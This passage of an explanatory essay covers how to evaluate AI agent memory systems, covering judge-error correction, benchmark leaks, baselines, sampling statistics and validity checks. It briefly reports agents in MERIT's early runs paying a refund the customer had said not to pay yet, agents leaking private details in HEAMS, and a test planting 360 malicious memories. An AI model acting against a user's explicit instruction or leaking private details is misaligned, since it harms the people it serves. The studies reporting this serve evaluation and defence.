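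If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, she can correct the score. Let *t* be the share of a system's answers that really are right, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score *p* includes both kinds of accepted answer:

*p* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*t*

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives

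*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and estimates *s* and *f* from a sample graded by people.

Suppose a system scores 80% and the judge accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If *f* is 0.11, the true score is 0.69/0.89, or about 78%. If *f* is 0.63, the true score is 0.17/0.37, or about 46%. The same published score could therefore come from a good memory or a poor one, depending on how vague the system's wrong answers are.

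Wrong keys have the opposite effect, because they make the judge reject right answers. If the judge rejects 6.4% of right answers for this reason, *s* is 0.936, and with *f* at 0.11 the corrected score rises from 78% to 84%.

Penfield Labs' test exposes a real weakness, but 63% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary wrong answer passes. Penfield wrote its answers to be vague, while real systems also make specific mistakes. The rate can't hold for every system, since one that scored 57% would have a true score of −16%. Judges have also done better on real answers. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person regraded 100 answers without seeing the judge's marks and agreed with it on whether 93 of them were acceptable, though that judge was a larger model than GPT-4o-mini. Agreement on the 50 LoCoMo answers was only 72% when "partially correct" was a separate category. In the *LazyMem* audit, the judge's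 only mistakes on LoCoMo were rejections of correct answers.

If *s* and *f* are the same for two systems, the difference between their observed scores is (*s* − *f*) times the true difference. A lenient judge then makes gaps look smaller but doesn't change the order. Penfield Labs is therefore wrong to argue that if a judge accepts 63% of wrong answers, nobody can interpret score differences smaller than that.

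The ranking of systems can change if *f*, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, differs between them. Suppose system X gives specific answers and gets 70% right, and the judge accepts 11% of its wrong answers. Its observed score is 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.30, or 73%. System Y gets only 60% right, but its wrong answers are vague, and the judge accepts 63% of them. Its observed score is 0.60 + 0.63 × 0.40, or 85%. Y scores 12 points higher than X, although its true accuracy is 10 points lower.

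A tester should therefore estimate *f* from each system's own wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one estimate for several models assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. The estimate also applies only to the judge used to make it. Spencer's second judge, for example, was stricter than the first.

The correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small. If a tester estimates *f* at 0.63 from 50 wrong answers, the 95% range for *f* runs from about 0.50 to 0.76, and the corrected score for a system that scored 80% could be anywhere from 17% to 60%. With an estimate of 0.11 from 50 wrong answers, the corrected score would stay between about 75% and 80%. Replacing a judge as lenient as the first makes more sense than correcting for its errors.

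### Ruling out other sources of a good score

An agent can also give right answers without using its memory system.

| Where a right answer might come from | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model's training data | Use invented names and facts, and run the agent without memory |
| Files or tools that contain the same fact | Remove questions the agent can answer from them |
| A context window that holds the whole history | Run the same model with the full history and no memory system |
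| A strong answering model that infers or guesses well | Keep the model fixed, and also give it exactly the right records |

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training data can contribute to scores. One of its tests asks questions that require a chain of facts from scientific articles. On the original questions, leading models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 without any memory, because they had read about the subjects in training. To disguise the facts, Xu and colleagues had a language model invent substitutes for the people, organizations, methods, numbers and years, then used a program to replace every occurrence in the documents, questions and answers.

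They write that with invented names, scores without memory fell to near zero, but their main results show this only for the longest chains of facts. An agent without memory scored 0.009 on questions that linked five or six facts, 0.290 on those that linked four and 0.330 on those that linked three. An agent could therefore still get some credit on the shorter questions without memory, which makes a memory system's score of 0.61 on them less impressive than it looks.

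The same results show why a tester should vary the difficulty. Keyword search scored 0.808 on chains of three facts, ahead of every memory system. On chains of five or six facts, it fell to 0.425, while A-Mem, a system that writes linked notes, scored 0.518. Notes that connect facts seem to help when no single passage resembles the question. But the benchmark has only 117 questions with chains that long, so A-Mem's lead over the next best system, which scored 0.482, could be due to chance.

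An agent can often answer questions about software by reading the code. Xu and colleagues therefore kept a bug as material only if it involved at least two important facts that nobody could recover from the code. They checked each question in three ways, because 62% of the questions that passed a single check turned out to be faulty. In ordinary coding tasks without this restriction, memory made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.8% of the tasks both with and without summaries of its earlier steps, presumably because it could reread the files.

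In many tests, the entire history now fits in a model's context window. *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) estimates that an hour of conversation a day produces only about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. The paper compared Mem0 with a model that read every earlier conversation. With fewer than 150 conversations, the model with the full history answered 70% to 82% of the harder questions correctly, and Mem0 answered 30% to 45%. The models and Mem0 have changed since 2025, so the size of that gap is out of date. The comparison is still worth repeating for any new system, because otherwise a developer could advertise a score of 60% when a customer would score higher without a memory system.

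At 300 conversations, answering a question from the full history took about 23 seconds and nine cents, while Mem0 took three to seven seconds and cost up to 95 times less. A memory system can be worth having for its price and speed even if it is less accurate.

Pakhomov and colleagues also point out that a system could find the relevant conversations in LongMemEval by their style rather than their content, because the benchmark's designers took the filler conversations from other datasets. Nobody has shown that any system does this. Pakhomov and colleagues avoided the risk by generating both kinds of conversation in the same way. They also discarded any question meant to depend on several messages if models could still answer it with one of those messages missing.

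The answering model matters most when questions need inference. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) criticizes LoCoMo for having many such questions, including one whose expected answer is that a speaker is "middle-class or wealthy". A system can retrieve every relevant record and still be marked wrong if its model draws a different conclusion.

To separate memory from inference, a tester can simulate perfect memory by giving the model exactly the records it needs. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) used such runs to select its tasks. In the benchmark, three fictional office workers have each sent an agent about 500,000 tokens of messages. In one message, a chief executive mentions still going to the café Blue Bottle "if i'm out early enough". Much later, she asks the agent to order a small latte for pickup because she is out early, and the agent has to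 choose the café. GPT-5.6-Luna tried each task twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. A task entered the benchmark only if the model passed both times with the messages and failed both times without them.

This rules out tasks that nobody could solve and many that need no memory, but two attempts are too few to catch all the tasks a model can sometimes guess. If a model can guess the café correctly 30% of the time, it will fail both attempts 49% of the time, so about half of such tasks would remain.

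Using a single model as the filter is also a problem. With Mem0's memory, the agents that Rathi and colleagues tested completed 71% of the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, 48% with MiniMax M3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5, which ran in a different harness. GPT-5.6-Luna could do all of these tasks with perfect memory, but the other models may have failed some of them even when given the right messages. Without a perfect-memory run for each model, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to memory.

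The order of the memory systems changed too. Mem0 came first with the two models in one harness, but another product, Honcho, came first with Claude Sonnet 5. Rathi and colleagues work for Mem0, so they have an interest in the ranking, although they published the result that went against their product. A tester who calls a memory system "the best" here also needs to name the model and harness for the claim to have a clear meaning.

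### Leaks, and memories that agents ignore

*Caching for the Future* (2026) describes two faults that its designers found in their benchmark before testing. Some questions revealed their own answers by mentioning the value that the system was supposed to remember, and several test cases shared one set of memories. Either fault would have raised the scores of simple systems.

Tasks that involve actions can leak answers in ways that quizzes can't. MERIT, the benchmark in *When Does Memory Help?*, tests agents that use tools for customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. Its tasks come in groups of linked sessions. For example, a customer and the agent agree on the amount of a partial refund in one session, but the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. Sometimes they change the amount in a later session. Finally, the customer asks for the refund without stating the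 amount.

Before each run, a program checks that the right amount appears neither in the final request nor in the database at the start. But in early runs, some agents paid the refund in the first session. The database then already showed the correct payment when the final session began, so these agents got credit without doing anything in that session. The benchmark now gives credit only if the agent makes the change during the final session.

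With these safeguards, agents without memory completed none of the memory-dependent tasks in the pilot study and between 83% and 100% of the tasks that didn't need memory. If removing the memory reduces scores to zero only on the tasks that depend on it, the tester has the kind of causal evidence Borsboom demands.

The study scored 23,440 sessions at a total cost of $42.57. On tasks where a value had changed, vector search returned the current value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A test that checked only whether the right record came back would have counted all 55 as successes.

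This number is less certain than the size of the study suggests. It comes from GPT-4.1-mini, an old model. If the 55 sessions were independent, the 95% range would be about 41% to 68%. A program decided whether the agent had used a value by looking for the exact text. A person who checked 100 of its decisions disagreed with seven, and in all seven the program had missed a value that the agent used in another format. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than 55%.

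MERIT also deliberately corrupts the memory in customer-support tasks by adding outdated, contradictory or irrelevant records at a rate of 10% or 30%. The only statistically reliable damage was to a system that combined a list of facts with vector search. Its success rate dropped by 25 percentage points when 30% of the records were outdated. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects, but the samples were too small to show that they are harmless.

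Results for a type of memory can depend heavily on its implementation. When the designers made summaries by cutting off the text, agents completed 0%, 15% and 0% of the tasks with changed values in the three areas. When a language model wrote the summaries, agents completed 100%, 70% and 100%. Someone who tested only the first version could have concluded that summaries don't work.

A model may also score low because it is cautious. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with changed values when it had the full transcripts, while the three main models completed all of them. It quoted the correct refund but then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the figure came only from messages in which it had repeated what the customer said. That may well be the right thing to do in a real shop, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.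 Without the run on full transcripts, a tester could easily have blamed the memory system.

### Memory systems against plain search

The no-memory run is an easy baseline to beat, since almost any memory is better than none. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one, a plain search of the raw history. The search software cuts the transcripts into pieces of about a thousand characters, finds candidates by both keywords and vectors, reranks them, and passes the best ones to the model. In a two-round version, the model can request a second search if it needs more evidence.

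They compared this with 11 memory systems on three benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 uses four-option questions to test memory of preferences that users imply. MINT-Eval tests memory when many similar facts interfere with one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model.

| What the model receives | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
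| Only the question | 9.0 | 25.6 | 3.8 |
| The full history | 68.4 | 45.4 | 28.7 |
| Results of one search | 77.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 |
| Results of two searches | 81.4 | 48.7 | 33.1 |
| Output of the best memory system | 79.4 | 50.2 | 33.3 |
| Exactly the right evidence | 84.6 | 72.9 | not tested |

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model and with GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all 99 combinations of system, model and benchmark, the memory systems beat the two-round search nine times, by at most 3.9 points, and the one-round search 22 times. Part of plain search's advantage therefore comes from letting the model search a second time, which a memory system could also do.

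He and colleagues worked to make the comparison fair. For plain search, they tried different ways of splitting the text, different search methods and different search models, and in most cases the results moved by only a few points. They also let most memory systems return more records than usual. A-Mem, for instance, scored 84% on LongMemEval-S with 15 records per question and 73% with its default of five.

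The comparison may still have favoured plain search, because He and colleagues matched the share of its store that each system showed the model, not the amount of text. If a system condenses a 115,000-token history to 20,000 tokens and shows the model a tenth of that, the model reads 2,000 tokens. With plain search over the raw history, a tenth is 11,500 tokens. A compact memory could therefore lose because the model saw less text. Someone who pays for each token might prefer to compare the systems using equal amounts of text.

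The averages also don't show what the systems are good at. With the Qwen model, SimpleMem scored 73.6% on LongMemEval-S, four points below the one-round search. On 12% of all questions, it failed where the search had succeeded, which implies that it succeeded on about 8% where the search had failed. The losses are what He and colleagues call the memory tax, and the gains are the memory benefit. When they added results from the raw history to SimpleMem's records, its score rose to 82.8%, higher than either version of plain search. The notes therefore improved results when added to the transcripts, but made them worse when used instead of the transcripts.

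Only part of the tax arises when systems write their records. He and colleagues traced sample facts into MemoryOS's store and found that 98.4% had survived without loss, yet the system scored only 73.4% on LongMemEval-S. Even when a record keeps a fact, splitting it, rewording it or mixing it with other material can make it harder to find.

The last row of the table shows how much room a benchmark leaves for improvement. On LongMemEval-S, a model with exactly the right evidence scored 84.6%, only about three points more than the two-round search. No memory system could have won by much unless it also helped the model to reason. On PersonaMem-v2 the gap was 24 points, so a better memory would have had room to show itself there, and the tested systems mostly failed to use that room. (The 25.6% without any history on that benchmark is about what random choice among four options would give.)

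The table suggests that LongMemEval-S tests more than context windows. Penfield Labs dismisses it as a context-window test because its histories of about 115,000 tokens fit in current models, but the Qwen model scored 13 points lower with the full history than with two searches, so finding the right passages still mattered. However, the benchmark gives little support to developers who claim that an elaborate memory store is better than simple search.

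### Repeated runs and questions about the same user

Even a fair comparison can depend on luck, because a single run can give a very different score from another. Vector search scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three runs of MERIT's customer-support tasks with changed values. Each run used a different random seed and had only ten groups of linked tasks.

*MemGym* reports that summaries raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on 288 dialogue tasks from 50.0% to 58.7%. In the paper's comparison with another type of memory, the same model scored 57.6% without memory, also on 288 dialogue tasks. The two rates without memory differ by 7.6 points, so unless the settings differed, variation between runs could account for most of the 8.7-point gain from summaries.

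Repeating a run reduces this kind of noise but doesn't add new questions or users, so small categories remain a problem however many times the test is run. LongMemEval has only 30 questions about preferences, and Pakhomov and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 18 points either way for that category. Penfield's *Proposal* reports that 56% of the comparisons between systems within a LoCoMo category are indistinguishable from noise.

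Testers can learn more from the same questions by comparing two systems' answers question by question. Suppose two systems answer 100 independent questions and do equally well on 88 of them. Of the other 12, one system does better on nine and the other on three, which gives the first a six-point lead. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that the first system is better.

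Most memory questions aren't independent of each other. If a system fails to record that a user has moved to Oslo, it may get her address, airport, dentist and commute wrong. Because those four mistakes have one cause, they are much weaker evidence about the system than one mistake about each of four users would be.

Statisticians describe this with a number ρ, which is 0 if answers about the same user are no more alike than answers about different users, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With *m* questions for each of several users, *N* questions in total carry about as much information as

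*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. LoCoMo has ten conversations and 1,540 ordinary questions, or 154 per conversation. If ρ is only 0.05, they are worth about 178 independent questions. For a system that scores 80%, the margin of error grows from two points to about six. Nobody should treat 0.05 as the true value, which a tester would have to estimate from the results, but the example shows that a small correlation matters when each user has many questions.

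LongMemEval has 500 questions, far fewer than LoCoMo, but each has its own history. Its overall score may therefore be more precise than LoCoMo's, although its categories are small.

A tester can handle this problem and the judge's errors together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, gives a procedure that carries over to memory tests:

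1. Draw users at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the observed score *p* from all the questions about those users.
3. Draw new values of *s* and *f* from the range that the human-graded sample allows.
4. Calculate the corrected score *t*.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

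To compare two systems, the tester repeatedly draws a sample of users, using the same sample for both systems, and records the difference in their scores. Errors caused by an unusually hard user then partly cancel out. MERIT resampled whole groups of linked tasks in this way. It made no correction for a judge's errors because a program checked the results.

The procedure needs a reasonable number of users. *DolphinBench* has 600 tasks but only three office workers, so a random draw often includes the same person two or three times, and the resulting range means little. Mem0's five-point lead over the agent's built-in memory with GPT-5.6-Luna amounts to 30 tasks, all about the same three people. Another thousand tasks about them would make the score more precise for those three, but a developer who wants to know how the system will work for other customers would learn more from fifty new people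 with a dozen tasks each.

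## Testing whether different measures agree

A test with a correct answer key, a strict judge and hundreds of users can still measure something other than the quality it is meant to measure. To check for this, a tester can measure the same quality in a second, very different way and see whether the results agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this idea into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*.

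Every test combines a quality with a method, and both affect the score. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Clever people probably don't have voices that much better than other people's, so it's more likely that raters who admired a teacher marked her up on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

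A researcher who uses only one method can't tell a halo effect from a real link between two qualities. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several qualities, each by several methods, and correlate every set of scores with every other. They call the table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix, using "trait" to mean a quality.

The methods being compared should differ as much as possible. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only reliability, but it becomes evidence of validity as the methods grow more different. When two LLM judges grade the same answers, their agreement is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

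### Three qualities, two methods

Suppose a tester measures recall, coherence and inspectability in 20 memory systems, using two methods. In the first, judged questions, she asks the agent about the user's history, about facts that depend on a recent change, and about what its memory holds and where that information came from. An LLM judge grades the answers. In the second, a store audit, a program reads the memory store without involving the agent and counts the facts stored correctly, the pairs of records that don't contradict each other, and the records that name their true source.

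These invented correlations could be the result. Bold type marks the same quality measured in both ways. (The six values of 0.27 are equal only to keep the example simple.)

| | Recall, judged | Coherence, judged | Inspectability, judged | Recall, audit | Coherence, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, judged | 0.74 | | | | |
| Inspectability, judged | 0.70 | 0.68 | | | |
| Recall, audit | **0.66** | 0.27 | 0.27 | | |
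| Coherence, audit | 0.27 | **0.31** | 0.27 | 0.35 | |
| Inspectability, audit | 0.27 | 0.27 | **0.22** | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Campbell and Fiske would make four checks:

1. The bold numbers should be clearly above zero.
2. Each should be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured in different ways, here 0.27.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured in the same way.
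4. The qualities should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses.

Recall has some support. Its correlation of 0.66 is far above 0.27 and higher than any correlation among the audits, but slightly below the correlations of 0.68 to 0.74 among the judged questions. So a system's judged recall score predicts its judged coherence score better than it predicts what the audit will find in its store.

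Coherence has hardly any support, because 0.31 is barely above 0.27. Inspectability has none, because its two measures agree less with each other than with measures of other qualities. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar real case, a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its subtests agreed less with one another than with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

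The fourth check adds little. Recall and coherence are the most closely related pair under both methods, but the differences are tiny.

The matrix also shows a method effect, meaning that the scores depend partly on how they are measured. Different qualities correlate at about 0.71 when the judge grades both, but at 0.27 when the judge grades one and the program counts the other. Something about the judged questions raises or lowers all three scores together, perhaps a bias toward fluent answers. The audits show little of this effect, since their scores for different qualities correlate at only 0.28 to 0.35. If the tester had published only the judged scores, readers might have concluded that good memory is a single quality.

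Real matrices often look worse than this one. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Their ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske admit that their examples give "a rather sorry picture" of the tests involved.

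A low correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault, or whether either is. The judged questions about inspectability test whether the agent reports its memory truthfully, while the audit tests whether the records still show where their contents came from. Both are parts of inspectability, and a system could easily have one without the other. If that explains the low correlation, the tester should split the concept, as psychologists did when they found that recall and priming could vary independently.

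All of these numbers are rough because there are only 20 systems. The 95% interval around coherence's 0.31 runs from about −0.15 to 0.66, so its two measures might be unrelated or agree as well as the recall measures seem to. For recall, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. The tester would need about 41 systems for the interval around a correlation of 0.31 to exclude zero. She could get more data points by changing the settings of the systems she has, but two versions of Mem0 would share most of their faults and shouldn't count as two independent systems.

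### What HEAMS found across five systems

No published study of agent memory compares anything close to 41 systems. HEAMS, by Goel and colleagues, covers the widest range of qualities. It compares five memory systems and an agent with no memory, all using the same language model. The ten benchmarks cover performance, privacy, user control and security, and the study records costs throughout.

In the privacy test, each agent had to write 729 messages. For each one, it had stored details about the user, some appropriate to share with the recipient and some not. A judge then checked whether the message was helpful and whether it leaked any details that shouldn't be shared. The table shows these results alongside those from two recall benchmarks and a test of whether the system forgets a fact on request. All figures are percentages.

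| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Helpful messages | Messages with a leak | Deletions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 93.8 | 51.0 | 94.7 | 69.0 | 0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 94.8 | 71.7 | 0 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 57.6 | 47 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 68.9 | 0 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 76.3 | 62.3 | 19 |

The system rankings on LoCoMo and LongMemEval correlate at −0.1, even though both benchmarks consist of questions about past conversations. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the in-context system, which ranks first on LoCoMo and last on LongMemEval. Without that system, the correlation is 0.8. It puts the most recent entries into the prompt up to a fixed limit, so it presumably loses older material when the history is long.

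On the privacy tasks, ranking the systems by helpfulness gives the same order as ranking them by how much they leak. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 120. But Goel and colleagues ran each system only once, and three of the helpfulness scores are within two points of each other, so another run could easily change the order. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that an agent that retrieves more details has more to share properly and more to leak.

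Leaks can be reduced without a comparable loss of helpfulness, which a correlation across five products would not have predicted. When Goel and colleagues had a language model check each memory that MilaMem retrieved and withhold sensitive details the task didn't need, the share of messages with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while helpfulness fell by less than five points.

A similar check at the write stage let users forbid whole topics, such as their health. It cut the share of forbidden facts that MilaMem returned from as much as 100% to at most 15.6%, but the system also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. To test security, Goel and colleagues planted 360 malicious memories. MilaMem's answers resisted 40% of them without checks and 88.6% with checks at both writing and retrieval. They ran this test only on MilaMem, so it can't show whether systems that remember well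 are also more secure.

Some zeros in the table result from how HEAMS connects to a product. For example, Mem0 can delete a record if given its identifier, but HEAMS's connection to Mem0 omits that function.

Goel and colleagues conclude that a system can perform well and still have poor privacy, and a single case such as HippoRAG 2 is enough to establish that. Many more systems would be needed to support the stronger claim that performance does not predict privacy at all. With five systems, even an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99.

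The suite also measures many qualities but mostly by one method, because GPT-4o-mini grades nearly all the answers. Campbell and Fiske complained about this kind of incomplete design. The opposite rankings for helpfulness and privacy are at least reassuring, since a judge that simply rewarded smooth writing would have produced similar rankings for both.

### Chats, work records and tasks

Evidence from different kinds of test is scarce because most developers use the same two benchmarks. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 memory systems from 2023 to 2026 and listed the benchmarks each had used. LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of the list. Half the systems had results from only one benchmark and no figures on cost or speed.

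*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on twelve scores. DCI-Lite, which leaves the history as raw text and lets an agent search it with ordinary file tools, came last on LoCoMo with 45.0% but had the best average rank across all the benchmarks. Mem-T, which uses a specially trained model to manage its memory, came first on LoCoMo with 66.5% but last on questions about an agent's database work, with 10.0%. DCI-Lite's overall lead was small, with an average rank of 3.67 compared with 4.00 for a model given as much of the history as would fit in its context window.

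Three of the scores come from questions about what an agent did earlier in a simulated household, on websites and in databases. The rankings of the ten methods on these three scores correlate with one another at 0.56 to 0.67, and with the LoCoMo ranking at −0.45 to −0.13. This looks like the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted, if recall of an agent's own work is one quality and recall of a chat is another, though the three sets of questions come from one benchmark and their shared format could explain part of the agreement. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only ten methods, and the confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.07 to 0.91.

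Chen and colleagues also ran a test similar to the store audit in the invented matrix. For 60 of the questions about agents' work, they had a coding agent check whether each system's store still contained the answer.

| System | Answers still in the store | Average score on the three sets |
|---|---|---|
| PlugMem | 98% | 19.9% |
| AMA-Agent | 83% | 21.3% |
| SimpleMem | 35% | 13.4% |
| HippoRAG | 10% | 20.8% |

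The audit found that PlugMem kept almost everything and HippoRAG almost nothing, yet they answered questions about equally well. PlugMem keeps the raw record, but its search returns a short note that often lacks the step needed to answer the question. HippoRAG dropped step numbers and actions when writing its graph. It still scored twice the maximum score implied by the audit, so the answering model may have guessed well or the audit may have been too strict. The audit measures what survives writing, while question scores also depend on search and use. We can expect two measures of recall to agree only if they cover the same stages.

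Question-answering tests and task-based tests can also rank memory designs differently. Huang and colleagues ran 11 designs in the same harness with three language models. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, a graph store scored highest on LoCoMo's questions. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent must find and move objects, the graph store completed only 23.1% of tasks, compared with 22.4% for an agent with no memory. The best design on ALFWorld, which distils past attempts into short strategies, completed 32.1%.

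The strategy design can't process conversations, so it has no LoCoMo score to support what Huang and colleagues call a reversal. A better example is the design that trains new information into the model's weights, which came second from last on LoCoMo and second on ALFWorld. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, the same design came last on ALFWorld, completing 3.0% of tasks. ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, and chance could explain the differences from an agent with no memory.

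Their most useful experiment varied how many records the agent received. On LoCoMo, every design they tried did better with 20 records than with one. On ALFWorld, success tended to fall as the number of records rose, and the strategy design's success rate dropped about seven points when the agent received five records instead of one. The answers to LoCoMo's questions about the past are in the records, so extra records do little harm, but an agent in the middle of an ALFWorld task also has to attend to its current situation. Measurements inside the smaller model fit this explanation, since more records drew its attention away from the current situation.

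A single change seems to improve quiz scores but damage task performance, which would be a reason not to call both "recall". However, Huang and colleagues used different models for the two tests, which may explain some of the difference.

### The same test with another model

The ranking of two memory methods can depend on which model answers the questions. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) compared two simple ways of answering LongMemEval questions, a plain search of the transcripts and a prompt containing the full history. With GPT-4o-mini, the two scored about the same (47.2% for search and 49.8% for the full history). The full history scored 14 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while search scored 31 points higher with Claude Sonnet. In 188 of 300 cases, Sonnet's reply was that it couldn't find the answer, even though the answer was in its prompt. These are all old models, and newer ones may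 handle long prompts better, but testing only one of them would have led to a conclusion that results from the others contradict.

Wang also changed the embedding model, the software that turns text into numbers for a vector store. On 88 questions, Mem0 answered 64 correctly and plain search answered 54. With a better embedding model and no other change, plain search answered 65. Mem0's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a weak search. The remaining one-question difference is effectively a tie, and the 88 questions cover only two of the benchmark's six types. Mem0 needed more than 1,000 language model calls and about two hours to process each history, while plain search needed about a minute.

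*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, also found that rankings are fragile. According to Spencer, they changed with both the underlying model and the benchmark.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the answering model and the embedding model are part of the method. A developer who reports that one system beats another on LongMemEval has shown this only for the pair of models used in the test. Repeating the test with a second answering model takes little work compared with building a new benchmark, and it would have exposed the disagreement that Wang found.

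### From three weeks to nine

Spencer found that the length of the history can also reverse a ranking. For six of the fictional users, Spencer tested each memory system after three, six and nine weeks of history, with questions about what was true at that date. In one system, a language model kept notes within a fixed size and dropped the least important material when they were full. Another system kept everything in a graph.

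| History | Curated notes | Graph store |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 81.2% | 75.9% |
| 6 weeks | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| 9 weeks | 78.4% | 90.4% |

A developer who tested at three weeks would have chosen the notes, which were 12 points behind by week nine.

Spencer attributes the reversal to the notes' size limit. On questions about the earliest weeks, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2% with the notes and rose from 94.4% to 100% with the graph. A model that read the entire transcript answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly across the three dates, so the age of the facts did not cause the drop.

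This explains why the notes declined, but not the whole reversal. Each percentage in the table comes from 324 answers. Between weeks three and nine, the number of correct answers fell by nine with the notes and rose by 47 with the graph. Only three of those 47 were on questions about the earliest weeks, so most of the change comes from the graph's improvement on other questions. The later questions may have been easier, since the model with the full transcript also improved, from 82.4% to 88.9%. If so, the size limit may have kept the notes from improving too.

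The result also only partly supports the earlier prediction that bounded stores lose old facts faster than unlimited ones. A vector store with no size limit fell from 88.9% to 70.4% on the early questions, almost as steeply as the notes. It still had the old records, but its search tended to return similar newer ones.

Six users is a small sample, and four came from the same template. Between week three and week nine, the graph improved relative to the notes by 9 to 37 points for five users, and the gap between them didn't change for the sixth. If there were no real trend in either direction, all five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time.

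DeepSeek, Spencer's second judge, disagreed with the first on 1,083 of the study's 8,985 answers and was stricter in 1,029 of those cases. Its marks still showed the same reversal. This time the graph gained for all six users, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, the lowest probability this test can give with six users.

Other results changed with the judge. At nine weeks, the first judge scored Spencer's own layered system above the model that read the full transcript, 93.2% to 88.9%, but DeepSeek scored the full-transcript model higher. The reversal between the notes and the graph is more credible because it appeared with two judges from different companies, although both graded the same answers from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

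### Agreement about nothing

In 2017 the psychologist Andrew Maul showed how easily answers can agree without measuring anything anyone intended. He took a questionnaire about whether people believe intelligence can change and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". Four hundred people then rated statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". According to *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a later study of the effect, the answers had high internal consistency and a clear statistical structure, which made the questionnaire excellent by the usual standards. The results also looked good in two more studies Maul did with meaningless items, including one in which all the items were identical.

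The participants may have been expressing something real. Someone who thinks people can change may agree that they can change how gavagai they are, and someone else may just tend to agree with statements. Either would make a person's answers consistent. We can infer from this consistency that the answers have a common cause, but not what the cause is, let alone that anybody is more gavagai than anybody else.

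A tester can use the same test on LLM judges. She invents an undefined quality, such as "tavility", and has two judges score 20 memory stores for tavility and coherence. If the judges agree as closely on tavility as on coherence, their agreement is no evidence that they are measuring coherence. They might both be responding to neat formatting, which she could check by scrambling the formatting without changing the facts and seeing whether both scores fall.

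Using different methods reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Judged and audited recall could still rise together just because some of the 20 systems use stronger language models, so the tester should run all 20 on the same model.

In *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, a comment on Maul's work, Torres Irribarra (2017) objects to debating whether an attribute is real without considering what people will use the instrument for. This seems right for agent memory. A coherence score that predicts which agents will send a user to the wrong city would be useful even if nobody agreed on what coherence is. However, agreement with another coherence score doesn't show that it can make that prediction.

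### Quizzes, tasks and everyday memory

Psychologists have argued before about whether performance on memory tests matters outside the laboratory. In 1978 Ulric Neisser complained that psychologists had hardly ever studied the aspects of memory that were interesting or important to people's lives. They had spent decades on lists of words and syllables, and he wanted them to study how people remember conversations, appointments and their own past. Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder replied in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989) that a natural setting has no scientific value in itself. In their view, results matter if they hold in other situations, and nobody can tell what produced a result in an uncontrolled setting.

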